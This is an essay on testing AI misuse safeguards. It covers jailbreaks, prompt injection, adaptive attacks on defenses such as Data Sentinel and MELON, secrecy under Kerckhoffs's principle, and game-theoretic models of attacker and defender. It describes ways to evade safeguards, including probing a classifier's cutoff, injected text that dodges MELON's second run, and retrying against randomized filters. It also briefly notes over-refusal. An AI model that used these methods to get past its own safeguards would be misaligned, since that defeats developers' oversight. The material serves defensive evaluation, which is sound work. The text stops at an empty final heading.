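# Why attackers who move second have the advantage, and why finite red-teaming cannot certify AI safeguards

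## Safeguards, jailbreaks and how robustness is tested

A misuse safeguard is any measure meant to stop an AI model from helping a user do serious harm. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, need safeguards because these models learn from vast amounts of text, and much of what they learn can be used for good or harm. Knowledge about pathogens, for example, can help a vaccine researcher but could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks among the most important risks.

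A developer has to choose and test its safeguards before it releases a model, so attackers can choose their methods with access to the finished product. Much of the difficulty in knowing whether a safeguard works comes from this order. The rest comes from the number of different things a user can type.

### The main kinds of safeguard

Refusal training works on the model itself. After its initial training on text, a model has broad abilities but no built-in safety rules, so developers train it further on examples of requests it should decline and reward it for answers that human raters or another AI system prefer. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this method changes surface behavior without removing the underlying capability. A model that refuses a blunt request may comply when the user rewords it or breaks it into steps. When developers push the training harder, the model also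 starts refusing legitimate requests, such as ordinary medical questions, a problem known as over-refusal.

A safeguard classifier is a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. It can block a request before the main model processes it, or check an answer as the main model writes it and stop it partway through. Some classifiers are ordinary language models instructed to flag harmful text, while developers train others specifically for this task. The classifiers that require the least computation are probes, which are small classifiers that use the main model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer).

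Every classifier needs a cutoff for what to block, and a stricter cutoff catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests from honest users. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses the term "safety margin" for the harmless requests it blocks out of caution. It set a wider margin than before for Claude Fable 5, the model it recalled in June 2026 and later redeployed.

Account monitoring works more slowly. The developer keeps logs, reviews past conversations for signs of abuse, and warns or bans the people responsible. Batch-level monitoring looks for attacks across many requests or accounts, because an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and send them from different accounts. Monitoring of this sort may not catch an attack until after the harmful answer has gone out, but it can then stop the attacker from making many more attempts.

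The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, adds two categories in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*: access safeguards, which deny some people access, and maintenance safeguards, which keep the other measures effective as new attacks appear. System safeguards act on people who already have access. The scheme does not cover measures against theft of the model.

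Developers usually stack several of these layers. Stacking helps less when the layers fail on the same prompts. Suppose two layers each miss one attack in 100. About one attack in 10,000 gets through both if their misses are independent, but one in 100 still gets through if they miss the same attacks.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that its safeguards fail. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two weaknesses that hand-written jailbreaks exploit. Some jailbreaks create a conflict between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put a request into a form that the model understands but that its safety training didn't cover, such as a little-used language.

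Jailbreaks vary in breadth, from narrow ones that unblock one request or a handful to universal ones, where a single technique unblocks most harmful requests in a whole domain. Breadth matters a lot to an attacker with a long project, because a plan with 20 steps needs 20 answers. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks includes breadth as one of four axes. The other three are how much the jailbreak adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how much work is needed to turn it into a working attack, and how easily someone could find it.

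A prompt injection is text that a third party plants in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to turn the model against its user's intent. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. (NIST calls the third-party kind *indirect* prompt injection and also recognizes a direct kind, in which the user overrides the application designer's instructions.) Misuse safeguards are meant to stop jailbreaks, but experiments on prompt injection are still relevant to them because researchers test both kinds of defense in much the same way.

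### What a tester assumes, and what a tester counts

Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail. Before testing starts, someone should write down a threat model, meaning the assumptions about what an attacker knows, can do and can spend. Without one, a failure to break the system is hard to interpret, because resisting a casual user with a free account is different from resisting a well-funded group with a month to work on the attack.

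The assumption testers vary most is how much the attacker knows about the system. A white-box attacker knows its parameters and internal states, and can calculate which change to a prompt most increases the chance of a forbidden answer. A black-box attacker sees only the system's responses and has to work by trial and error. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) calls these conditions open-box and closed-box. An attacker's knowledge can also fall between the two. For example, some services reveal the probability the model gave to each possible next word, so an attacker can tell whether a failed attempt came close.

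The assumption people most often leave out is how much computing power the attacker has. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) deliberately give the attacker a lot of it, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to break. A developer who worries mainly about amateurs could reasonably assume much less, as long as the developer says the result applies only to amateurs.

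Testers usually summarize their findings as an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which an attack works. They must state whether they are counting attempts or requests. If an attack works on 2 percent of attempts, whatever the request, and an attacker tries each request 100 times, the chance that at least one attempt works is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent, assuming the attempts are independent. The same attack then has a success rate of 2 percent by attempt and about 87 percent by request, so a reader who sees only one of these figures can be badly misled.

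Other choices also affect the measured success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that a success rate estimates a definite quantity only once the tester has fixed what counts as success, which mix of harmful requests the attacker cares about, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Two rates that differ in any of these measure different quantities.

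Even a single answer can be hard to classify as a successful or failed attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that responds to a request for fake news with a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and notes that the story is false. A program that only looks for words of refusal finds none and records a successful attack, but a human reader may well decide that the headline could not harm anyone.

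### A filter and the 101st attack

Suppose a developer collects 100 jailbreaks from the internet and builds a filter that blocks them all. The developer tests the finished system on the same 100 and reports an attack success rate of zero. This is a static evaluation, which uses a fixed set of attacks written before the defense or without regard to it. A user then tries a few of the old jailbreaks, works out that the filter detects them by their elaborate role-play, and writes a new one without role-play that gets through. The new jailbreak is an adaptive attack, one that somebody designs or tunes after seeing the defense or its responses.

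The developer correctly counted zero successes in 100 attacks, but those attacks are not a representative sample of the attacks to come. The attacker behind the 101st wrote it specifically to avoid whatever stopped the first 100.

A more careful developer might build the filter from 80 of the jailbreaks and hold back 20 for the test, which is normal practice elsewhere in machine learning. That would show whether the filter had just memorized those 80. But the test still would not be adaptive, because the people who wrote the other 20 had never seen the filter either.

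A standard attack program can search automatically for new prompts that get past a defense, but it may still be a weak test if nobody has adapted it to that defense and it runs with little compute. Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve published defenses with adaptive attacks, object to this kind of test as well as to fixed lists of prompts.

### How often, against what, and whether at all

People who ask whether a safeguard "works" may be asking any of three questions, which can have very different answers: how often it fails on ordinary traffic, how often it fails on a given set of attacks, or whether any prompt defeats it.

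A safeguard's failure rate is the probability that it fails on a prompt drawn from a stated distribution, so it depends on which prompts are counted. Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts a day, of which a thousand seek seriously harmful help, and the safeguard misses ten of those. Its failure rate is one in a million over all traffic but one in 100 over the harmful requests. The first figure is so low mainly because most users ask for nothing harmful. A success rate measured over a set of jailbreaks can also mislead. Suppose red-teamers run 100 known jailbreaks against the same system and five work, for a success rate of 5 percent. If one of the five is a universal jailbreak, anyone who learns of it can get past the safeguard almost every time.

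Let *f*(*x*) be the probability that the safeguard fails on prompt *x*. Average-case robustness concerns averages of *f*(*x*). The failure rate on traffic is the average over the prompts that users send, and the attack success rate on a test set, with one attempt per attack, estimates the average over the attacks in the set. Worst-case robustness concerns the maximum of *f*(*x*) over every possible prompt, which determines whether any prompt defeats the safeguard. A low maximum guarantees low averages, but low averages hardly limit the maximum, because a prompt that nobody sends and no tester tries has no weight in either average.

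A worst-case standard can also be too strict. Under that standard, a safeguard fails if a prompt extracts a single harmful sentence once, even though that sentence may help nobody. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* instead uses red-teaming to estimate how much effort a malicious user needs to evade the safeguards. This estimate is neither an average nor a maximum over prompts, and a developer can aim to make evasion difficult without claiming that it is impossible.

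### The two claims

One claim is that tests with known attacks overstate a safeguard's strength, because real attackers choose their method after the developer has finalized the defense. The other is that no finite number of passed tests can show that every prompt is safe.

Strictly speaking, the number of possible prompts is finite, because models handle text in pieces called tokens and accept prompts only up to some maximum length. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of just 100 tokens, so testing can only ever cover a tiny fraction of them.

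The claim that attackers gain an advantage by moving second is independent of the claim that finite testing cannot certify a safeguard, though people tend to conflate them. NIST comes close to doing so when it warns that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities open to attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck". Imagine an assistant that accepts only 500 fixed questions from a menu. A developer could test all 500, and if every answer were safe, that finite test would certify the assistant. Attackers can still gain an advantage by moving second. If the developer tests and fixes only the 100 questions that attackers are known to favor, the result will overstate the assistant's safety, because attackers who find those questions blocked will move on to the other 400.

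In the reverse case, prompts come from people who know nothing about the safeguard and never adapt to it, and the developer tests the safeguard on a random sample of those prompts. Nobody moves second, and the test does not systematically overstate the safeguard's robustness. Yet after 1,000 passes, the safeguard may still fail on the next prompt, and prompts too rare to appear in the sample remain untested.

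Adding another thousand old jailbreaks to a static test doesn't address the advantage attackers get from moving second. Testing for that requires testers who study the defense and then attack it. They make the test much better, but if they give up after a month without a success, they have still tried only a finite number of prompts and can't rule out that another would work.

Certifying a safeguard means establishing, with stated confidence, that its failure rate or worst case lies below a stated limit. For example, a large enough random sample of last month's traffic could support the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that a safeguard fails on fewer than one in 1,000 of that month's prompts. It would give no assurance about a prompt that somebody writes next month with knowledge of the safeguard. A clean result, meaning a test in which no failure was observed, supports certification only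 if the developer can show how the test prompts relate to the prompts that the certificate is supposed to cover.

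## Kerckhoffs's principle and what secrecy can protect

A threat model has to state how much the attacker knows about the defense. Cryptographers usually assume that the attacker knows everything except a short secret called the key. They call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle. A developer that relies on keeping the design of its safeguards secret is assuming an attacker who knows less. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the developer is hiding and how long it can stay hidden.

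### The requirement of 1883

Kerckhoffs wrote *La cryptographie militaire*, an article of January 1883, for an army that was learning to send its orders by telegraph. Guillot, in *Auguste Kerckhoffs et la cryptographie militaire*, reads it as mainly about what the spread of the telegraph meant for the organization of military cipher services. A few private correspondents can use almost any ingenious cipher, but army commanders need one that will serve indefinitely, because they cannot agree on a new one at short notice. Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for such a cipher. Everyone accepted the three about convenience, such as ease of use. The other three were contentious: the cipher should be unbreakable in practice, if not mathematically; it should need no secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm; and its users should be able to memorize the key and change it whenever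 they liked.

Kerckhoffs objected to requiring secrecy for codebooks, tables and machines, but not for keys. He worried less about traitors than about capture in battle. If many officers carry the codebook, the enemy may capture a copy in any battle, so in practice only commanders-in-chief get to use it. Kerckhoffs wanted the war ministry to accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and that neighboring countries could copy if they wished. His principle requires a cipher to keep working even if someone publishes it, but doesn't require anyone to publish it.

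In *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), the mathematician Claude Shannon also assumed that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key. He called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic", because designers should expect the enemy to find their system out eventually.

Shannon also accounted for a hidden design by treating it as part of the key. If an eavesdropper doesn't know which of three types of cipher produced a message, that multiplies the possibilities by three. By comparison, a simple substitution cipher, which swaps each letter of the alphabet for another, has 26! possible keys, or about 4 × 10^26. Even that cipher is weak, because about 30 letters of coded English are usually enough to determine the message. By this reckoning, a hidden design is a very short key, with only as many possible values as there are designs an informed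 outsider would consider plausible.

A leaked key also does less damage than a leaked design. *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that people can easily use different keys at different times and places, which keeps the damage from a lost key local, but cannot easily vary a design. Replacing a leaked design is also harder, because someone has to invent a new one, test it from scratch and install it everywhere. If a key is random, its owner can also calculate how much guessing an attacker would need, which nobody can do for a design.

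Kerckhoffs thought the freedom to change keys was essential but deceptive, because an army would be wrong to count on changing them during a long campaign. The same caution applies to any secret that a developer could replace in theory but never does.

### What could serve as the key

The recipient of a coded message holds a key that the enemy lacks. A chatbot has to answer honest strangers who hold no key, through the same interface that attackers use. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) gives two examples closer to this situation. A child-proof lock usually has no key and works only because a toddler can't figure out the mechanism. DVD copy protection has to keep the film from the same customer who is entitled to watch it, so the manufacturer hides the decryption key somewhere obscure on every disc.

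Developers keep parts of their safeguards secret, and some of those parts might serve the same purpose as a cryptographic key. To serve it well, a secret has to be easy to replace and stay hidden from someone who can send queries and read the replies.

An attacker can find a prompt that works without knowing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which are far too many to guess. Hiding the weights mainly prevents white-box attacks, which use them to calculate which changes to a prompt would help. Nasr and colleagues consider such attacks unreliable against language models and generally recommend attacks that work directly on text. Changing a cipher's key makes the old key useless for new messages, but replacing a model's weights requires more training and doesn't guarantee that old jailbreaks will stop working.

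A classifier's cutoff is much easier to change, since it is a single number, but it is also easy to work around. Suppose the classifier scores requests from 0 to 1, and an attacker can rewrite a request to score slightly higher or lower. He can locate the cutoff to within 0.01 in seven tries by checking whether a version gets through and halving the range each time. He may not need to find the cutoff, because a request that scores far below any plausible cutoff will pass wherever the developer has set it. The developer also cannot lower the cutoff very far without blocking too many honest users.

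Developers can rewrite a hidden prompt, the instructions they place ahead of the user's text, in minutes, but attackers can often succeed without reading it. Nasr and colleagues recount that developers once appended short commands such as "browsing: disable", and attackers soon learned to answer with the opposite command. In their own tests of more elaborate defensive prompts, the same types of attack succeeded with the prompts as without them. Rewording a hidden prompt is unlikely to stop an attack that works whether or not the prompt is there.

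The rules a classifier enforces are hard to hide completely, because customers need to know roughly what a service prohibits and every blocked request reveals something about the rules. Changing them may mean retraining the classifier. Nasr and colleagues attacked detectors with both secret and published designs, which offers some evidence on whether hiding a design helps. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against Model Armor, a proprietary detector from Google, and against two detectors with published designs, but 71 percent of the time against a third published detector. The attack program received each detector's verdicts and confidence scores, which probably made up for much of the missing information about Model Armor's design. An attacker who saw only refusals might have had a harder time.

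None of these secrets is much like a key. If the developer generated a new random string for each request, that string would be like a key, because it is trivial to replace and the attacker can't work it out from earlier replies. At least one published defense relies on such a string.

### Data Sentinel and MELON

Data Sentinel is a defense against prompt injection. Before the main model reads outside text, a separate detector model receives the text with an instruction to repeat a secret string once and ignore everything else. If the detector repeats the string, the system treats the text as safe. Otherwise, the system flags the text, on the assumption that something in it has taken control of the detector. Its developers trained the detector to be especially sensitive to adaptive attacks and reported that it missed almost none of the attacks they tried.

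Nasr and colleagues tested it on two tasks, judging whether a text is positive or negative in tone and judging whether it is spam. They told the main model to do one of these, and the attacker had to add a passage that made it do the other without setting off the detector. An attacking language model learned to write such passages by reinforcement learning, meaning that it tried many and received a higher reward for those that worked better. Data Sentinel failed in every case. The main model performed the attacker's task with over 80 percent accuracy, whichever of the two it was, and this is about what an undefended model would have managed. (The figure is the share of texts the model classified correctly for the attacker, so it can't be compared directly with an attack success rate.)

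The published example redescribes the job, making spam detection the main task and the tone of the text supporting evidence. It doesn't contain the secret string, which the attacker never had to guess, so a longer string or a new one for every request would not have stopped the attack. Data Sentinel had a proper key, but it also relied on the false assumption that any text able to redirect the main model would distract the detector too.

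MELON, which protects models that can use tools such as email or a calendar, hides a procedure that runs the model twice. The first run is normal, and MELON records every action the model takes with its tools. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless request to summarize what the tools returned. If the model repeats any of its earlier actions, even though the user's request no longer calls for them, MELON attributes them to instructions planted in the tools' output. An attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no obvious reason to prepare for it.

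Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON with a program that repeatedly rewrites its planted text and keeps the most successful versions. Without any knowledge of the defense, the program succeeded in 76 percent of attacks because it happened to find texts that triggered the harmful action only in the first run. When they gave it full knowledge of MELON's paper and code, it quickly found text that tells the model to ignore the harmful instruction if it is summarizing, and the success rate rose to 95 percent.

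That gap of 19 percentage points means secrecy prevented only a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also accounted for about four fifths of MELON's protection. MELON stopped 24 percent of attacks when attackers didn't know about the defense and 5 percent when they did, so it gave little protection either way. If a second attack on the same target had an independent 76 percent chance of success, at least one of two tries without knowledge of the defense would succeed about 94 percent of the time, close to the 95 percent for a single try with that knowledge. The 94 percent estimate is probably too high, since some targets may resist repeatedly for the same reason.

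The two rates are for one model, Llama-3.3-70B, and don't show how much work the program did to reach them. Because Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker plenty of computing power, a secret that doubled the length of the search without stopping the attack would hardly change the rates, though it might matter a lot to an amateur. So although their results are good evidence that secrecy didn't save MELON, we can't infer much from them about how long it delayed the attack.

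### The case for obscurity

Pavlovic thinks that Kerckhoffs's principle assumes too capable an attacker. Cryptographers stopped assuming unlimited computing power long ago, he argues, yet they still assume an "omnipotent programmer" who will find any workable attack that exists. Some attacks may be easy to run but very hard to think of. He imagines a system that nobody could break without also producing a proof that P ≠ NP, a conjecture in computer science that carries a $1 million prize. Most experts believe that the proof exists, so an attack may well exist too, but nobody has found the proof after many years of trying. Such a system would be safe enough for a bank account holding a million dollars, because a thief would leave behind a proof worth more than the stolen money.

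This is a good argument that the difficulty of inventing an attack adds some security, and it applies fairly well to jailbreaks, which are easy to copy and sometimes hard to invent. It is a weaker argument for hiding the design, since the attacker in the example can read all of the system's code and still fail to find an attack. The argument also weakens as programs take over the work of inventing attacks, as the search program did against MELON.

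Pavlovic has another argument that does support hiding. Attackers can query the system as they please, but the system can't query them, and he believes this imbalance explains much of their advantage. A defender can reduce it by studying the attackers and concealing its own methods. He illustrates the value of studying attackers with a toy model of two armies fighting over territory. A defender who only repairs his borders loses to an attacker who can see where they are weakest, but he wins in the long run if he gives up a little ground to draw the attacker in and observe him. Pavlovic admits the model is crude, because its attacker takes every bait. He also accepts that obscurity "wears out". The DVD cipher, for example, was so weak that any computer fast enough to play a disc could find the key in 18 seconds, but its obscurity protected it for everyday purposes until programmers reverse-engineered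 the scheme.

*What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (Swire, 2001) examines how quickly a secret stops being effective, using the standard example of a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser but fails once trespassers can come back, learn where it is and tell their friends. People attacking software can usually do all three. If a program has traps on 11 of its 12 hidden paths, an attacker with one chance would be foolish to try, but a hacker with plenty of copies can try every path and post the safe one online.

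A language model that anyone can easily query is much more like the software than the pit. In an exchange on a security mailing list, Aitel objected that an attacker can run any program as often as he needs to. Swire replied that this objection fails when the program runs on someone else's system and the attacker has no continuous access to it (quoted in Aitel, 2004, *Re: Security & Obscurity*). Most commercial chatbots run on the developer's own computers, where the developer can limit attempts and close accounts, so each probe carries some risk for the attacker and secrets last longer. However, somebody who has downloaded a model's weights can probe it indefinitely without anyone noticing.

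Swire also distinguishes the pit from a hidden camera. People discover a pit by falling into it, but a burglar can walk past a camera many times and learn nothing, provided the owner doesn't publish the pictures. By this reasoning, developers have a better case for concealing how they monitor accounts than for concealing what a filter blocks. Attackers learn a little about a filter each time it refuses a request. They learn nothing from monitoring that logs suspicious patterns until the developer acts on it, and even a ban may not reveal which request triggered it.

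Secrecy also has disadvantages for the defender. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarizes Swire's later article, which weighs how much a disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. Secrecy suits an army, which can brief its own side privately and order it to fix a weakness. It suits widely used software less well, because the vendor cannot inform all the friendly users without also informing hostile ones. An AI company that runs its own model is closer to the army, since it can repair the model without telling anyone, but it then loses the help of outsiders who might have found the weakness first. The company may also have commercial reasons for secrecy. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire treats the effects on security and competition as largely independent, so a company's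 decision to hide a design is weak evidence that hiding it makes anyone safer.

The most modest claim for secrecy is that it delays attackers. Military experts made this argument to Kerckhoffs, saying that an order matters for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every later one in the same key. Both replies apply to jailbreaks. Help with a dangerous pathogen is still harmful after a week, and once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, it works on every further request in its domain until the developer blocks it.

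Even so, delay is useful if the developer uses the time, for instance to detect the probing and ban the account, or to fix the weakness before many people know of it. If nobody is watching for attacks, secrecy only postpones the harm.

### How much to tell a red team

Secrecy can make attacks harder on a defense that would hold without it, or it can be the only protection. Testers who don't know the design can't tell which is the case. Suppose two developers each hire a team of such testers, and each team gets harmful answers to 5 of 100 test requests. Both designs then leak, and the number of harmful answers rises to 8 for the first developer and 90 for the second. The teams had reported the same result because each had measured the combined effect of the secrecy and the underlying defense.

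Nasr and colleagues therefore urge AI companies to give human red-teamers the details of every defense in the system. They advise academic researchers to release their code and to spend some time attacking their own defenses first, since the designer of a defense is often best placed to see how it fails. Withholding details from testers may not make a defense look strong anyway, since human participants in the same study got past every defense they faced with limited information and feedback.

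Real attackers don't get a briefing, so an informed test may overstate the immediate danger, which is a reason to run an uninformed test as well. If two teams of similar skill attack the same safeguard and only one knows the design, the difference between their results is a rough estimate of how much protection the secrecy adds. Briefing a single team halfway through costs less, but its second result then includes the benefit of practice. The developer should treat the uninformed result as valid only until the design leaks. Briefing testers also increases the number of people who could leak it, which was Kerckhoffs's own worry about codebooks. But if briefing ten contractors could ruin a safeguard, it is already at risk from any employee who changes jobs.

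Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a developer should withhold from testers only what it would quickly replace after a leak. A random string that changes with every request qualifies, but a classifier's categories and a hidden prompt that has stayed the same for months do not. The case of weights is less clear, because they are expensive to replace but much harder to leak than a sentence about how a filter works. A developer can reasonably test without disclosing them, as long as it states that the result holds only while they remain secret.

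## Stackelberg games and the value of moving second

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, chooses first, and the other, the follower, sees that choice before responding. The game is named after Heinrich von Stackelberg, an economist who in the 1930s studied markets in which one firm sets its output before its rival does. With misuse safeguards, the developer is the leader and the attacker is the follower, so an attacker who has studied a safeguard can pick the attack that works best against it.

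The leader commits to a choice, which it can't change once the follower has seen it. A developer can patch a safeguard later, but until then every attacker faces the same version. The follower's best response is the option that serves it best given the leader's choice. A sensible leader works out the follower's best response to each option the leader has, then picks the one that leaves the leader best off.

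Let *L*(*d*, *a*) be the rate at which attack *a* succeeds against defense *d*. For each defense, the developer should expect the attack with the highest success rate, so it wants the defense for which that highest rate is lowest. Its problem is to find

min over *d* of max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*).

If the attacker had to commit first and the developer could respond, the result would be

max over *a* of min over *d* of *L*(*d*, *a*).

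The second number is never larger than the first, because a developer who sees the attack can still choose the defense it would have chosen without seeing it. The difference between the two is the value of moving second.

### Two filters and two attacks

Suppose attackers know two kinds of jailbreak, role-play and translating the request into a little-used language. The developer has a filter for each, but can run only one at a time because running both would block too many harmless requests. Each attack succeeds 10 percent of the time against the filter built for it and 90 percent of the time against the other.

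| | Role-play attack | Translation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play filter | 10% | 90% |
| Translation filter | 90% | 10% |

If the attacker sees which filter is running, he uses the attack it doesn't match and succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the developer sees the attack first, it runs the matching filter and the attacker succeeds 10 percent of the time. The order of moves therefore changes the attacker's success rate by 80 percentage points, even though the filters are equally good. A static evaluation that tested the role-play filter only against role-play attacks would measure the 10 percent rate.

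Now suppose the developer flips a fair coin for each request to decide which filter to run. The attacker knows the odds but not the result. Whichever attack he picks meets the matching filter half the time, so it succeeds 50 percent of the time. Any other odds would help him. If the developer ran the role-play filter 70 percent of the time, for example, translation attacks would succeed 66 percent of the time.

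The attacker also can't do better than 50 percent by announcing his odds first. If he mixes the two attacks evenly, each filter lets through half of them. The two orders of play now give the same result, so neither side gains by moving second.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the min-max and the max-min are equal in any two-player zero-sum game (one where each side's gain is the other's loss) with finitely many choices, provided both players may randomize. This minimax theorem fits well with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the developer can publish everything except the outcome of each random draw.

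### What randomizing depends on

The right odds depend on which attacks are in the table. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022) computes such odds for image classifiers by treating the best known attacks and defenses as a finite zero-sum game and solving it with linear programming, a standard optimization method. These odds are optimal only against the listed attacks. If someone finds a third jailbreak that succeeds 80 percent of the time against both filters, the attacker can succeed at least 80 percent of the time whatever odds the defender chooses, and randomizing improves on a single known filter by only 10 points.

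Something similar happened to an early randomized defense for images. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie and colleagues (2017) randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. An attacker could know the range of sizes but not the size the program would draw. Xie and colleagues considered attacks planned around a small set of fixed patterns, and dismissed an attack over many more patterns as computationally "impossible". In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye and colleagues (2018) got past the defense by optimizing each image against the whole distribution of random choices. The changes they found worked for most draws, so they didn't need to guess which one the program would make.

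Von Neumann's theorem also requires a finite number of choices, whereas a classifier can draw the boundary between two categories in infinitely many ways. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters*, studied this infinite game for an attacker who can change each image slightly and incurs a small penalty for doing so. They proved that without randomization the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning no pair of choices that are best responses to each other. The attacker's best response to any fixed classifier makes some other classifier better for the defender. They also proved that for every fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a better worst case.

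Pinot and colleagues tested a random mixture of classifiers on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small images. Under a strong adaptive attack, the mixture classified 55 percent of images correctly, compared with 42 percent for the usual defense, a single classifier trained on attacked images. They left open whether the game has an equilibrium when the players randomize. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier et al., 2021) showed that if both players can randomize, the game has the same value whichever player moves first. That value can still be bad for the defender, since even the mixture misclassified 45 percent of images under attack.

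### Why retries bring the advantage back

All of these results are for a single attempt. Over five attempts, randomizing loses nearly all of its benefit. An attacker who faces the coin-flipping developer five times, with a fresh flip each time, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 percent. If the developer did not randomize, an attacker who knew the filter would almost certainly succeed within five tries. If the developer could see and match every attack in advance, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once would be 41 percent.

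The minimax theorem still holds, but the payoffs have changed so that the developer now loses if a single attack succeeds.

Flipping the coin only once per account doesn't solve the problem. If a role-play attack fails, the attacker can infer that he is probably facing the role-play filter, so he switches to translation. His chance of success within two tries is 91 percent, compared with 75 percent if the developer flips again for each request.

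Randomness can even make a defense worse than a fixed one. A fixed filter that blocks a prompt will block it again when the attacker resends it. Imagine one filter that always blocks the same half of an attacker's prompts, and another that blocks every prompt half the time. On a single pass, both let through 50 percent. If the attacker sends everything five times, the fixed filter still lets through 50 percent, while the random one lets through about 97 percent. (He could reword the blocked prompts, but that takes more work than resending them.)

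Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, therefore argue that designers should avoid randomness where possible if attackers know the model's internals. They add that deterministic defenses are easier to evaluate, and that a truly robust defense loses nothing by becoming deterministic. This doesn't contradict Pinot and colleagues' proof, which is about the error rate under a single attack. Which result matters more depends on what the attacker loses when an attempt fails. Randomizing is useful if the attacker loses their account after one failure, but much less useful if they can try again without penalty.

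Chatbots usually pick each word by chance from a set of likely ones, so their behavior is partly random whether or not their developers want it to be. A model may refuse a prompt and then answer it on the next attempt.

### Training against the best response

Brückner and Scheffer applied the Stackelberg model to machine learning in 2011, in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*. Their main example was spam filtering. Machine learning normally assumes that future data will resemble the training data, but spammers rewrite their messages to get past the email provider's filter. In Brückner and Scheffer's model, the provider is the leader. It predicts how spammers will change their messages in response to its filter, and chooses the filter by training on those predicted messages as well as the spam it has already received.

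Adversarial training follows the same idea with the two sides in direct opposition. *Beyond Local vs. External* (2026) traces it to zero-sum games and cites a 2017 paper by Madry and colleagues, whose version for images has become standard. If θ stands for the classifier's parameters and δ for the attacker's change to an image *x* with the correct label *y*, the developer looks for

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of max over δ of loss(θ, *x* + δ, *y*).

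In practice, an attack program looks for the most damaging δ against the current classifier, the developer adjusts θ so that the classifier labels the altered image correctly, and the two steps repeat many thousands of times.

The guarantee depends on finding the inner maximum. The attack program finds a strong δ but usually can't prove that it is the strongest, so the loss it reports may be well below the true worst case. The developer also has to define which changes are allowed. For images, these are usually small shifts in each pixel, but nobody has a comparable definition for text that covers every way of rewording a harmful request.

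### When committing first helps

In a zero-sum game, seeing the other side's choice never hurts, so the leader, who moves first, does best by revealing as little as possible. Committing first can help if both sides dislike some of the same outcomes. Von Stengel and Zamir proved that, apart from some cases involving ties, a leader who can commit to the probabilities of its moves does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the same game with simultaneous moves.

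Account monitoring is a good example. Suppose the developer loses 1 unit by reviewing an account and 10 if misuse goes unreviewed. A would-be misuser gains 1 if his account isn't reviewed, loses 4 if it is, and gets nothing if he stays away. He does better to stay away if the chance of a review is above 20 percent.

If the developer can't commit to a review rate, it has no reason to keep reviewing accounts once misuse stops, and misusers know that. In equilibrium, the developer reviews 20 percent of accounts, misusers attack 10 percent of the time, and the developer loses 1 unit on average. If it instead commits publicly to reviewing 21 percent, misuse stops and its loss falls to 0.21 units. The improvement comes from misusers' confidence that the reviews will continue, since the review rate barely changes.

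At exactly 20 percent, the misuser is indifferent. *Distributed Containment of a Compromised Agent through Repulsive Cages* (2026) describes the two usual conventions for such ties. In the optimistic convention the follower picks the option that is best for the leader, and in the pessimistic one he picks the option that is worst for the leader. The extra percentage point breaks the tie, so neither assumption is needed.

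This complicates the case for hiding how monitoring works. A developer should hide which accounts it will review, but if it also hides how often it reviews them, it loses much of the deterrent effect.

Security agencies use the same reasoning to schedule patrols, including at Los Angeles International Airport. *Strategic Decision Focused Learning* (2026) gives the example of a game ranger who predicts where elephants are and commits to a patrol plan. The poachers see the plan and, in the worst case, also know where the elephants are. Committing helps the ranger only if the prediction is good enough. An AI developer will face the same problem if it misjudges which harmful requests attackers care about.

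Real attackers don't calculate exact best responses. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) simulates a network with eight nodes and varies the attacker's precision from nearly random to nearly perfect. The defender's score (higher is better) stayed between about −47 and −51, while a defender who acted at random scored −87. In that game, at least, choosing the commitment well mattered far more than knowing how precise the attacker would be.

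### How much deterrence costs

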